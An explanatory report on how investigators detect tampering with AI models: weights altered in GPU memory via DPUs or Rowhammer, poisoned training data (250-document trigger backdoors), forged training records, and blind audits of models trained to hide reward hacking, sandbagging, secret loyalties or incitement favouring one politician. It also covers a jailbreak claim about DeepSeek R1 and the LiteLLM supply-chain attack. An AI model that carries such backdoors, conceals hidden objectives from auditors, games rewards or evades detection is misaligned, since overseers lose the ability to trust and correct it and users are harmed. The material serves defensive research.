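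An intruder on the host may not need the management hardware. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) ran an attack in which a malicious Python module rewrote weights in GPU memory to corrupt a model's answers. The attack used Rank-One Model Editing, which makes the same kind of compact change as the uvᵀ edit in the matrix example above.

### How one flipped bit can ruin a model

Attackers can also change memory without writing to it. Memory chips hold each bit as a small electric charge, and a technique called Rowhammer reads one row of cells so rapidly that it can flip bits in neighbouring rows. The 2025 paper GPUHammer describes using Rowhammer to flip bits in a model's weights on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card. Eclypsium reports that the model's accuracy fell from 80% to under 1%.

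The damage can be this large because of how computers store numbers. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction f. The value, leaving aside a few special cases, is

± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

For 0.5, the exponent bits are 01110, which is 14, and the fraction is zero, so the value is 2^(−1). Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30, so the value becomes 2^15, or 32,768. If the input to that weight is 0.3, its contribution to the next layer rises from 0.15 to about 9,830 and far exceeds all the others. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead would change 0.5 to about 0.5005, which would rarely matter.

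Any accuracy test would reveal sabotage as crude as a collapse to 1% accuracy. Using Rowhammer to plant a hidden backdoor would be much harder, because the attacker would have to flip particular bits, and only some memory cells are weak enough to flip.

The standard defence is error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits alongside the data. The usual kind repairs one flipped bit in a block and detects two, but larger groups of flips can go undetected. It somewhat reduces speed or capacity, so some operators leave it off. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) covers two later attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, which work only when a different memory protection is disabled.

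### Why the evidence disappears

The altered weights last only as long as the server keeps them loaded, and a restart replaces them with a clean copy. Restarting is the natural response when a model behaves strangely, so the operator may destroy the evidence while fixing the problem.

The server's logs may also contain no trace of the change, because the operating system on the main processor writes them and a DPU can alter memory without involving that processor. When that happens, the probability of creating a record, the first of the three steps that determine a log's detection power, d, is near zero.

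Investigators can check network records for connections to the management hardware, and compare the software on the baseboard management controller (BMC) and data processing unit (DPU) with the manufacturer's signed versions. A bootkit could falsify a device's own report of what it is running, so investigators can't rely on it. Reinstalling the server's operating system may not remove the intruder. In 2019, Eclypsium found a way to plant code in BMCs that survives both a new operating system and the server's transfer to another customer.

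### Copying and rehashing the weights in memory

The best evidence is a copy of the memory made before anyone restarts the server. Investigators can subtract the stored weights from this copy. The result is easier to interpret than the same comparison for a suspect checkpoint, because no legitimate training happens between loading a model and running it. Once investigators allow for changes that the loading program makes, such as rounding the weights to a lower precision, every difference should be zero.

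Getting an accurate copy of the weights in memory is difficult because the intruder may control the machine. A compromised operating system could give the copying program the original weights instead of the altered ones. The size of the weights is a minor obstacle, since copying 140 GB at an illustrative 10 GB per second takes 14 seconds.

A developer can also hash the weights in memory at regular intervals and compare each result with a hash computed just after a clean load. The stored file's hash may not work as the reference, since loading programs often rearrange weights or split them across several GPUs. The chance of detection depends on how long the change lasts. If the check runs once an hour and an intruder alters the weights for ten minutes at a random time, the chance of catching the change is about 1 in 6. An intruder who knows the schedule can avoid detection by making the change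 and reversing it between checks. Running the checks at random times removes that advantage.

Stojaczyk and Tinoco, of the security company Stealthium, propose watching the GPU continuously. Their sensor links every program that starts on the GPU to the Python code that launched it. In work still in progress, they also detect the change in the weights and record the chain of function calls that caused it, which would give investigators its source. But they tested this on an attack they ran themselves. Tracking launches alone could also miss a write from a DPU, which need not start any program on the GPU.

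### What error correction and attestation cover

Error-correcting memory checks whether bits still match what was last written, but it does not check who wrote them. When an intruder writes new weights through a DPU, the memory system computes new check bits for them and reports no error. d is therefore zero for such an attack, no matter how well error correction works against Rowhammer.

A sudden run of corrected errors may be a trace of Rowhammer, although ageing hardware can cause the same pattern. Operators can collect GPU error events with NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* reports that researchers found this tool exposed on more than 2,000 GPU servers at about 300 organisations. A flaw, since fixed, let outsiders crash the exporter without logging in, which would have left operators unable to see what their GPUs were doing.

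Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which software or data was loaded on a machine. In the process NVIDIA describes, the GPU and the main processor each supply a signed report, and a remote service compares the reports with known-good values. The server receives secrets, such as the key that decrypts the model, only if the reports match those values. NVIDIA calls this "typically a one-time startup event".

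So attestation can have a high d for altered software at startup and still be uninformative about a change made an hour later. Attestation is usually part of confidential computing, in which the hardware also shields a running program's memory from the rest of the machine. That shield could block a write from a DPU, so a valid attestation is useful evidence if it shows that the shield was on. The shield may also prevent investigators from copying the memory.

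All this assumes that nobody has tampered with the chip. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes HAMLOCK, an attack on image-recognition models that run on custom chips. The attacker changes at most three neurons so that they produce unusually high values when a trigger appears in an image. On an ordinary chip, the model still classifies the image correctly. The attacker's chip contains two small extra circuits, one that detects the high values and one that forces the wrong answer.

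The simplest version misclassified every image with the trigger when it ran on the malicious chip. Without the chip, the model misclassified less than 1% of those images, and two standard backdoor detectors found no backdoor. Running the same image on another maker's chip would reveal the difference.

### Replaying logged requests

In a replay, investigators load the verified file on a trusted machine, enter a logged request again and compare the reply with the one the user received. This still works after a restart has erased the altered weights, as long as the log has survived. If the conversation about chest pain had been logged, a replay would probably have produced different advice.

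The log needs to hold the full input, the reply, the settings, the model version and the seed, which is the number that starts the server's random number generator. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so without the seed, two runs can differ even if nobody has altered the weights.

Even with the same seed, machines that haven't been tampered with give slightly different numbers, because computers round after each addition and different hardware or software adds numbers in a different order. In the 16-bit format above, numbers just over 2,048 are two apart. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which rounds back to 2,048, and the same happens when another 1 is added. But adding the two 1s together first gives 2, which brings the total to 2,050. A model does billions of additions, and a tiny difference can occasionally change which token it chooses. After that, the replies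 from two machines may diverge completely.

DiFR, a method that Karvonen and colleagues developed in 2025, measures how large a rounding error would be needed to explain a mismatch. It comes in two versions. Token-DiFR uses the fact that many systems pick the token with the highest value of log p + g, where p is the token's probability and g is a random number fixed by the seed. The verifier recomputes these totals and finds how far the logged token falls below the highest one. In this invented example, the verifier would choose B:

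| Token | Probability p | log p | Random number g | Total | Gap to the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −0.693 | 0.100 | −0.593 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.30 | −1.204 | 0.620 | −0.584 | 0 |
| C | 0.20 | −1.609 | −0.500 | −2.109 | 1.525 |

If the log contains A, a rounding error of 0.009 would explain it. If it contains C, the gap is far too large for ordinary rounding to explain, even though C is a plausible word with a probability of 20%. The verifier checks each new token using the logged text up to that point, so an early mismatch doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison.

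*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Token-DiFR can detect a model with weights compressed to 4 bits, without the server sending the verifier any extra data. Within 300 tokens, it reaches an AUC above 0.999, meaning that a random sample from the compressed model looks more suspicious than a random honest one more than 99.9% of the time. Activation-DiFR also compares short fingerprints of the model's activations. It needs as few as two tokens for the same accuracy and sends 25% to 75% less data than earlier fingerprint methods.

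These figures don't apply to a small backdoor. Compression to 4 bits changes nearly every weight and affects almost any reply, whereas a ten-neuron edit may affect only replies to a trigger. In that case, d is near zero for ordinary requests, but replaying a request that contains the trigger could reveal the edit at once. Investigators should therefore start with the replies that someone has complained about.

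If there are no complaints, the developer can replay a random sample of requests. Suppose an intruder's edit changed 50 replies and the developer replays 1% of all requests. The sample has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, chance of including at least one changed reply. With 500 changed replies, the chance is over 99%. Replaying a reply takes less computing time than generating it, because the verifier already has the whole reply and can process its tokens together. Rinberg and colleagues report that this typically has 3 to 10 times the throughput of generation, so replaying 1% of requests would take roughly 0.1% to 0.3% of the original computing time.

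The verifier should run on separate hardware and software, so that an intruder has to compromise both systems. The seed should come from outside the server, or the intruder could try different seeds until one produced the reply he wanted. Rinberg and colleagues also propose using replay to detect stolen weights that an intruder hides in a model's ordinary replies.

A mismatch shows that the two machines computed different results, but the cause may be a software bug or a wrong setting. Hardware can also matter more than usual if someone has designed the model to exploit it. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a model trained first to request a tool and then to suppress the request in a way that depended on the exact rounding of an NVIDIA A100 GPU. The same weights did nothing unusual on the A100 but ran a command on a Mac. An investigator who replayed the Mac's request on an A100 would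 see a large mismatch and might wrongly conclude that someone had altered the Mac's memory. Replaying it on a second, trusted Mac would correct the mistake.

### Checking a reply without running the model again

Customers usually lack the weights and the powerful machine that replay requires. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a server did a computation correctly without revealing the weights. But Rinberg and colleagues report that producing one takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for a model the size of Llama 2, so proving a 300-token reply would take at least eight hours.

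Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, propose a method that needs less computation. The server keeps its activations from the run and sends the customer a commitment, a short value that binds the server to them. The customer then asks about a few points in the layers that most affect the output, and the server has to prove that its answers match the commitment.

The proof uses polynomials. Suppose the server has three activations, 3, 5 and 11, and treats them as the values of f(x) = 2x² + 3 at x = 0, 1 and 2. If it claims that f(1) = 5, then f(x) − 5 must be divisible by x − 1:

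(2x² + 3 − 5) / (x − 1) = 2x + 2

The division is exact, so the claim is true. If the server falsely claimed that f(1) = 6, the division would leave a remainder of −1. In the real scheme, the customer checks this relation at a secret point, in encoded form, without seeing the whole polynomial. A trusted party has to create the secret point beforehand, since anyone who knew it could forge proofs. Baser and colleagues use polynomials with several variables, which are faster to compute. For 4,096 values, using two variables instead of one cut the time from 4.1 seconds to 0.125 seconds.

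For Llama 2, the method adds 0.97% to the time of a normal run for the server and 0.12% for the customer. The customer never reruns the model, so the rounding differences between two machines don't arise. DiFR needs a threshold that tolerates those differences, so it can miss a sufficiently small change.

The commitment makes it nearly certain that the server can't change its activations after committing to them, but Baser and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish where those activations came from. A server running weights altered in memory can therefore make a valid commitment to the activations those weights produce. The chance of catching a wrong answer depends on which points the customer asks about. The paper claims up to 48% more robustness to tailored attacks than the best earlier method that needs a GPU for checking, but this is a relative improvement and can't be used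 as d.

A third approach uses only the probabilities that a model gives to each possible next token. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) bases this approach on the last two steps of nearly every language model. The first step scales the internal result to a fixed length, which places it on a sphere. The second multiplies it by a fixed matrix, which stretches the sphere into an ellipse specific to that model.

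In two dimensions, suppose the matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second alone. To test the output (1.8, 0.8), the verifier undoes the stretch and gets (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, so the output fits the model. The output (1.8, 1.0) becomes (0.6, 1.0), which has length 1.17, so it must have come from elsewhere. In tests on four open models, the true source was always the closest match by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished the final version of one model, Olmo 2, from the checkpoint just before it.

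The verifier doesn't need the user's request or most of the weights, but the server must have logged the probabilities as well as the text. An outsider would find the signature very hard to forge, because the time needed to reconstruct the ellipse grows with the sixth power of the length of the internal result, so doubling the length makes the work take 64 times as long. An intruder on the server doesn't need to forge it, because he already has the right final layer. The test will probably reveal whether he has swapped in another model, since that changes the ellipse, but it would miss an edit to ten neurons in an earlier layer, because every altered reply would still lie on the original ellipse.

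## Poisoned training data: tracing a bad behaviour back to its source

If a model learned a bad behaviour in training, its stored file contains that behaviour too, so a replay will match and a signature made after training will be valid. Investigators then have to search the training data, where the harmful part may be tiny.

### How little poison a backdoor needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch to test researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that share is an impractical amount of text.

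The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The researchers trained each one on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio for efficient training. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran each combination three times.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted a model that wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish. They measured this using perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict.

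The backdoor worked in all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents, but in none with 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 was already enough to make the text noticeably worse. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the 600-million-weight model's training text and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's. They took up roughly 2 MB, far too little to stand out in network traffic.

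The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data in two further experiments. In one, the researchers taught an existing model to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. In the other, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

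Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the safety training a model gets before release. They also say that more complex behaviours, such as an agent acting maliciously only in certain situations, may need more data. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, adds that the pattern may not hold for models above 13 billion weights. It thinks the attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training set. An intruder who can write to the developer's storage does not have that difficulty, so investigators should plan for a few hundred bad documents.

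### Why sampling the data fails

Imagine a training set of a billion documents, 250 of them bad. Investigators who read 100,000 at random have this chance of seeing at least one:

1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 2.5%

Investigators would have to read about 12 million documents for a 95% chance of encountering a bad one. They would also have to recognise it, which is easy for random gibberish but hard for a programming example with a subtle security flaw.

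Automatic filters can check all the training data, but they would have to be extremely accurate. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker can submit 1,000 times as much to compensate. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, even that would be only 0.00029% of the data. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean documents would also flag 10 million in a set of a billion, and only about one in 40,000 of the flagged documents would be poisoned.

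The search is easy if the developer hashed every document before the intrusion, because comparing the current data with those hashes reveals each added or changed document. The hashes don't help if the poison came from the public web with the rest of the data. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) point out in *Poison Forensics* that an attacker can break into a server after the developer has screened the data and before training starts. The developer should therefore hash the data immediately after screening and check it against those hashes as the training job loads it.

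### Working back from one bad answer

Tracing becomes much easier once someone has seen the model misbehave and knows which input caused it. If the trigger is an unusual string, an ordinary text search may find every poisoned document. But a trigger can also be a common word or a date, and poisoned data can teach a behaviour without mentioning it, as the experiment with owls showed.

Shan and colleagues built what they believe was the first tool for this task. It needs the model, all its training data, and one input with the wrong answer that the model gave. It looks for guilty groups of examples, because a backdoor usually comes from many examples together and removing one changes almost nothing. It works as follows:

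1. For each training example, calculate how the weights in the model's last layer would shift if the model had to forget that example and give every possible answer the same probability.
2. Split the examples into two clusters, so that those with similar shifts are together.
3. For each cluster, make a copy of the model and train it briefly to forget that cluster while still performing well on the rest of the data.
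4. Give each copy the input that caused the wrong answer. If a copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model, treat the cluster it forgot as innocent and discard it.
5. Repeat with the remaining examples until there is nothing more to split or discard.

For example, the original model might give the wrong answer with 95% confidence. If that confidence is 97% in a copy with cluster A unlearned and 10% in a copy with cluster B unlearned, the poison is in B.

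Shan and colleagues tested the tool on six kinds of attack against image classifiers and a malware detector. At least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. The slowest search covered 2.6 million face images and took about three and a half hours. In one attack, the examples it missed had little effect, since removing them lowered the attack's success by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for an equal number of poisoned examples chosen at random. The researchers also tried four ways of evading the tool, and the most effective lowered its accuracy by less than 4%.

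These results don't carry over to the training set of a large language model. In the standard backdoor tests, poison made up 10% of the data, more than 60,000 times its share of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model. On one set of 50,000 images, the reported figures imply that about 25 of the 45,000 clean images were wrongly flagged. At that rate, a search of a billion documents would wrongly flag about 550,000 clean ones. Shan and colleagues also assume that the attacker changed only the data. If an intruder edited the weights directly, the training set would contain no poisoned documents to find.

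Newer methods do well on small sets of text. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests one called RepT, which traces a language model's answer through its internal representations. Researchers poisoned 5% of a set of 5,000 instructions and replies by adding the trigger "TY" and changing the sentiment of the reply. Starting from a prompt that set off the backdoor, RepT identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Competing methods based on gradients, the calculated effects of examples on the weights, did badly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. Souly and colleagues also used 250 poisoned examples, but a set of a billion documents is 200,000 times larger than the one RepT searched. The result is therefore encouraging mainly for investigators who suspect a fine-tuning set.

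*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) looks for the training files behind a coding assistant's malicious completion. It compares its approach with methods including Poison Forensics, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin. The last two originated in systems that look up documents before they answer. Tracing is easier in such a system because investigators can start with the passages it retrieved. There is no such list linking each answer to training documents, so any document in the training data may have contributed.

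According to Banerjee and Aarne, it is still an open problem whether defenders who know the bad behaviour can reliably find the examples that caused it. They cite Phantom Transfer, a poisoning technique that got past data defences even when the defenders knew exactly what the attack targeted.

### Searching through saved checkpoints

Saved checkpoints can show when a behaviour appeared. With 1,000 of them, investigators start by testing number 500. If it misbehaves, they test number 250 next; otherwise, they test number 750. Each test halves the range, so about ten tests narrow the change to a thousandth of the training run, or a million documents out of a billion.

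This works only if the behaviour persists once it appears. Souly and colleagues found that their language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean text. The test must also be reliable, because one mistake sends the search into the wrong half. If a test misses the behaviour 10% of the time, and five of the ten checkpoints have it, the chance of getting all five right is 59%. Running each test three times raises that chance to over 99%, provided the misses are independent.

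Some backdoors hardly show in an unfinished model. Anthropic notes that researchers can reliably measure certain backdoors, such as those that produce insecure code, only after fine-tuning the model for the relevant task. Investigators would therefore have to fine-tune a copy of each checkpoint before testing it.

Even a perfect search of the checkpoints shows only when the backdoor began to work, which may be long after the model first trained on poisoned documents. In the runs with 250 poisoned documents, the trigger had little effect for roughly the first half of training. It began to work after the model had trained on between 100 and 250 of these documents, depending on the model. The last checkpoint to pass the test may therefore have already trained on most of the poisoned documents needed to create the backdoor.

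The search is useless without the trigger, because every checkpoint behaves normally, all ten tests find nothing, and d is zero. Strings that only resemble the trigger are little help, since the language-switching models mostly ignored them. If the trigger were a pair of words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 2.5 billion pairs to try. At 1,000 a second, that would take 29 days for a single checkpoint, and investigators would still need to know what misbehaviour to look for. Poison Forensics also needs a known misbehaviour because it starts from a bad answer, so finding a behaviour that nobody has noticed requires other methods.

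### Checking the training record

Tracing can find a bad document only if it is in the data investigators search. An intruder may have fed extra text to the training job without adding it to the stored dataset, or replaced a checkpoint halfway through training.

Repeating the training run would take far too much computation, and rounding differences between machines mean that even a faithful repeat would not give exactly the same weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a check that needs less computation, called proof-of-training-data, for a regulator who doesn't trust the developer. The developer hands over the data, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints, and the regulator tests whether that data could have produced those weights. A developer can run the same tests on its own records after a break-in.

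It has to prepare before training. It hashes each document d₁ to dₙ, joins the hashes to a random number r, and hashes the result to get a seed:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the training documents. Changing one letter in one document gives a different seed and an unrelated order, so it is very hard to invent a second dataset later that fits the same checkpoints.

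The next test works because a model predicts text it has just been trained on slightly better than text it has never seen. Suppose the loss on unseen text stays at 3.2 through one stretch of training, while the loss on one group of documents falls from 3.2 to 3.0. The model was probably trained on those documents during that stretch. Choi and colleagues could detect this pattern by checking 1% of the documents in each stretch, and they put the computation needed for the new tests at 1.3% of that used in the original training.

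For a suspicious stretch of training, the investigators load the checkpoint at its start, train on the listed documents, and compare the result with the next saved checkpoint. To calculate the error, they divide the gap between the two by the average distance the weights moved in the two runs. If both runs moved the weights 10 units and ended 0.3 units apart, the error is 3%. An error well above that of reruns of accurately recorded training shows the record is wrong somewhere.

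Choi and colleagues tried these checks on GPT-2, a small model, and on the published checkpoints of the Pythia model family. They considered several ways to fake a record.

| False record | How the forger makes it | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Glued runs | Joins the start of one run to the end of another | The weights jump at the join, and the later checkpoints show no memory of the earlier data |
| Interpolation | Fills the jump with averages of the two checkpoints | The averaged checkpoints fail the memory test |
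| Convenient start or data | Picks starting weights, documents or an order that lead to the desired result | The seed fixes the starting weights and the order |
| Missing data | Claims documents that the model never read | The memory test shows too little improvement on them |
| Hidden extra data | Trains on documents that the record leaves out | A rerun gives different weights if the addition is large enough |

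The method is weakest at detecting data that was added to training but left off the list, such as an intruder's 250 documents. Choi and colleagues say that it cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. The smallest addition in their main experiment was 5% of one stretch of training, or about 25 million tokens, which is nearly 60 times the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. If the poisoned documents are on the list, every test passes because the list is accurate.

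Exactly repeatable training would make the check much stronger, since one extra document in a stretch of training would then normally produce different weights. Banerjee and Aarne call repeatable training a promising direction that needs more research. Investigators would still have to rerun the right stretch, and if they rerun 20 out of 1,000 at random, they have only a 2% chance of including it. Narrowing the range first with a checkpoint search would therefore save a lot of work.

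Later papers examine how such records can be forged. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) distinguishes forgers who start with false data or code and train with it from forgers who invent the checkpoints and then construct data to fit. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that a successful forgery could give the same model two valid records, one with a certain document and one without it, and nobody could tell which was true. Choi and colleagues use the seed to counter earlier attacks of this kind, though they don't claim to have proved that it always works.

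*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls for more work on the robustness of these methods. It also notes that the protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, where much of the data is generated during training. The paper raises the concern that the developer must disclose its data, weights and code, but this matters less when a developer is investigating itself. Such a developer also has no reason to forge the record and mainly has to stop the intruder from forging it, for example by storing the seed and the hash of each checkpoint outside the company.

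### Did text on GitHub change DeepSeek R1?

Banerjee and Aarne's claim that Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1 rests on a single blog post, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025). The post describes a prompt that told R1 to research what Pliny says about "liberating" AI models and then to liberate itself. R1 dropped its restrictions even though it had no internet connection. Figueroa and Pliny conclude that it had learned to do this from Pliny's public code repository, which contained jailbreaks for more than 25 models. They also say that an acquaintance predicted in July 2024 that planted text would take about six months to affect new models.

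The post is reasonable evidence that a user could get R1 to break its rules, but weak evidence of why. R1 may have been trained on other text about Pliny, or it may have responded the same way to any prompt that told it to liberate itself. Figueroa and Pliny report no inspection of the training data and no statement from DeepSeek. They cite Figueroa's own post on X as confirmation. If the prompt had an 80% chance of working on a model trained on the repository and a 50% chance on any other, its success would raise a 30% estimate that R1 was trained on the repository to only about 41%.

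Outsiders could have tested the claim further by replacing Pliny's name with an invented one to see whether the name mattered. They could also have checked whether R1 could continue passages found only in the repository, since success would have been better evidence that it had trained on them. Only DeepSeek could do the decisive test, which is to train a copy of R1 without the repository. R1 quite plausibly trained on Pliny's text, since developers often use public code, but nobody has shown that this text caused the behaviour.

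### Which training jobs did LiteLLM touch?

The evidence for the break-in at LiteLLM is much stronger than the evidence for any effect on a model. LiteLLM is a Python package that developers use to send requests to different AI providers. According to Tencent's *The LiteLLM Poisoning Incident with 480 Million Downloads* (2026), the attackers first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's makers ran when building their software. The altered scanner stole the token for publishing new versions, and the attackers used it to release versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 under LiteLLM's name. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* reports that these versions collected credentials, spread through Kubernetes (a system for managing groups of servers), and installed a backdoor for running commands later.

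*You Can't Unbake a Cake* (Shook, 2026) says the malicious versions were available for less than five hours on 24 March 2026. It names Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, among the victims, and says affected companies were trying to work out which training jobs had relied on the package. The article appeared on an investment firm's site and promotes several security companies. It identifies no training job or model that anyone found altered, so it is a reason to check them but weak evidence that any were altered.

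A developer can begin with its installation logs and saved container images, which show which machines had either version. A machine could have downloaded the package only during those five hours, but an installed copy may have run for much longer, and stolen credentials work until someone replaces them. The developer then has to work out what the attackers could have changed from each machine or with each credential. A training job deserves close attention if the attackers could have written to its data, code or checkpoints. The developer can check those files against earlier hashes and rerun part of the training.

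None of these three accounts reports that the attackers altered training data. Shook says they planned to work with extortion groups, which fits theft better than sabotage. But their backdoor could run any command, so examining the malware cannot show everything they did with it. The extortion group Lapsus$ claims to have taken training datasets from Mercor. A stolen dataset could help an attacker write poisoned examples that resemble the genuine ones.

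### The cost of going back

If poison entered during fine-tuning, the developer can return to the model from before that stage and repeat it fairly cheaply. Removing poison from the main training run costs far more. RAND cites a cost of $78 million for GPT-4. If a run at that cost had 250 poisoned documents spread evenly through it, and a backdoor first appeared 60% of the way through, restarting just before that point would cost about $31 million, but the model would already have read about 150 of the documents. Restarting at 20% would cost about $62 million and leave about 50. Since 100 documents were too few for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, 50 may be harmless, but another behaviour might need fewer, and only a full restart would remove them all.

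Restarting training on the same data would bring the backdoor back. If the tracing has not identified the bad documents, the developer has to drop every source the intruder could have altered, and much clean text with them. Removing documents also changes the seed. Choi and colleagues allow for data that arrives in batches, each with its own seed, so the developer could record the restart as a new batch.

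Continuing to train on clean text would be cheaper, and Souly and colleagues think it may eventually remove some backdoors. In their three tests, the backdoors weakened unevenly. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A developer who uses this method needs to know the trigger to tell when the backdoor is gone.

The developer may also have to retrain later models that were trained on text the poisoned model generated. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each piece of synthetic training data. Without that record, the developer has to discard all the generated text from the period or accept the risk of keeping it.

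## Blind audits: looking for hidden behaviour without a trusted copy

Investigators may have only a suspect model, with no trusted copy to compare its weights against and no known bad answer to trace back through the training data. They may lack a trusted copy because the intruder got in before the company made its oldest backup, or because the company downloaded the model from a publisher it can't question.

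In a black-box audit, auditors can only send text to the model and read its output. In a white-box audit, they can also inspect its weights and activations.

### Practising on deliberately compromised models

Researchers can measure an audit's detection power, d, only on models whose hidden behaviour they already know. Since nobody has published a confirmed case of a covertly altered frontier model, they plant hidden behaviours in models and have auditors who don't know the answer look for them. They call these models model organisms, after the animals biologists study in place of people.

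The resulting d applies to that behaviour, planted in that way, and could be too high or too low for a real intruder. Researchers mostly work with small models and budgets, but they also take care to hide the behaviour, which an intruder in a hurry might not do.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind audit as a game. They trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, and four teams with different levels of access tried to identify it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

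Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, report that asking the model directly had a 0% success rate in the game under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders, a white-box method, could recover the objective. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a model's activations into separate features, such as one for legal language or one for flattery. A feature that is unexpectedly active gives auditors a lead.

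Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that needs no access to the weights. A chat model normally writes the assistant's side of a conversation, and that is where it has learned not to disclose its hidden behaviour. If auditors make it write the user's side instead, its output may disclose that behaviour.

Four teams are too few to rank these methods, and no team can play twice because it would already know the answer. In another 2025 game, run by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough for auditors to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

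### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They made versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours were obvious, such as constant flattery. One was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another version hid messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when the context suggested that it was generating training data.

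They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. One had the model imitate evasive answers, and the other also penalised confessions. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them, they produced 56 models.

The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the suspect model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

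| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without help | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

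One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, a behaviour that ordinary chat rarely exposed. When the model was forced to write users' messages, many of the users it invented claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated staff of different companies and found the favouritism.

White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones, which seems to contradict the earlier game. The agent using the tools is probably part of the reason. In one case the autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, which was close, since the model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. But the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Altering activations towards honesty made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. A skilled human team might do better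 with the same evidence. The best black-box tools require control over the raw text that enters the model, which developers have but ordinary customers of a chat service usually don't.

The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and been trained to imitate evasive answers. On models that had learned from conversations and been penalised for confessing, it succeeded in 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An investigator doesn't know which method an intruder used, so the lower figure is safer to plan with.

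Even that figure does not exactly measure d, because all 56 models had something to find and the agent had that information. On a clean model, it would still have made ten guesses, and investigators would have had to check and dismiss each one.

### Loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger planted a narrower and more dangerous loyalty. They fine-tuned three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, to favour a politician they call A. When a user reveals extreme views and acting on them would benefit A, the model encourages the user to act, for instance through political violence or sabotage. In other conversations it behaves like a normal assistant.

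The training data consisted of 60,237 synthetic conversations. In some, the model encouraged the user. In others it refused, either because the user lacked those views or because a different politician would benefit. In new conversations designed to trigger the loyalty, it appeared about 70% of the time at every model size. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user lacked the views and 1% of those about another politician. In a 7-billion-weight version trained without the refusals, those rates were 22% and 19% respectively, so the refusals made the loyalty much harder to find by accident.

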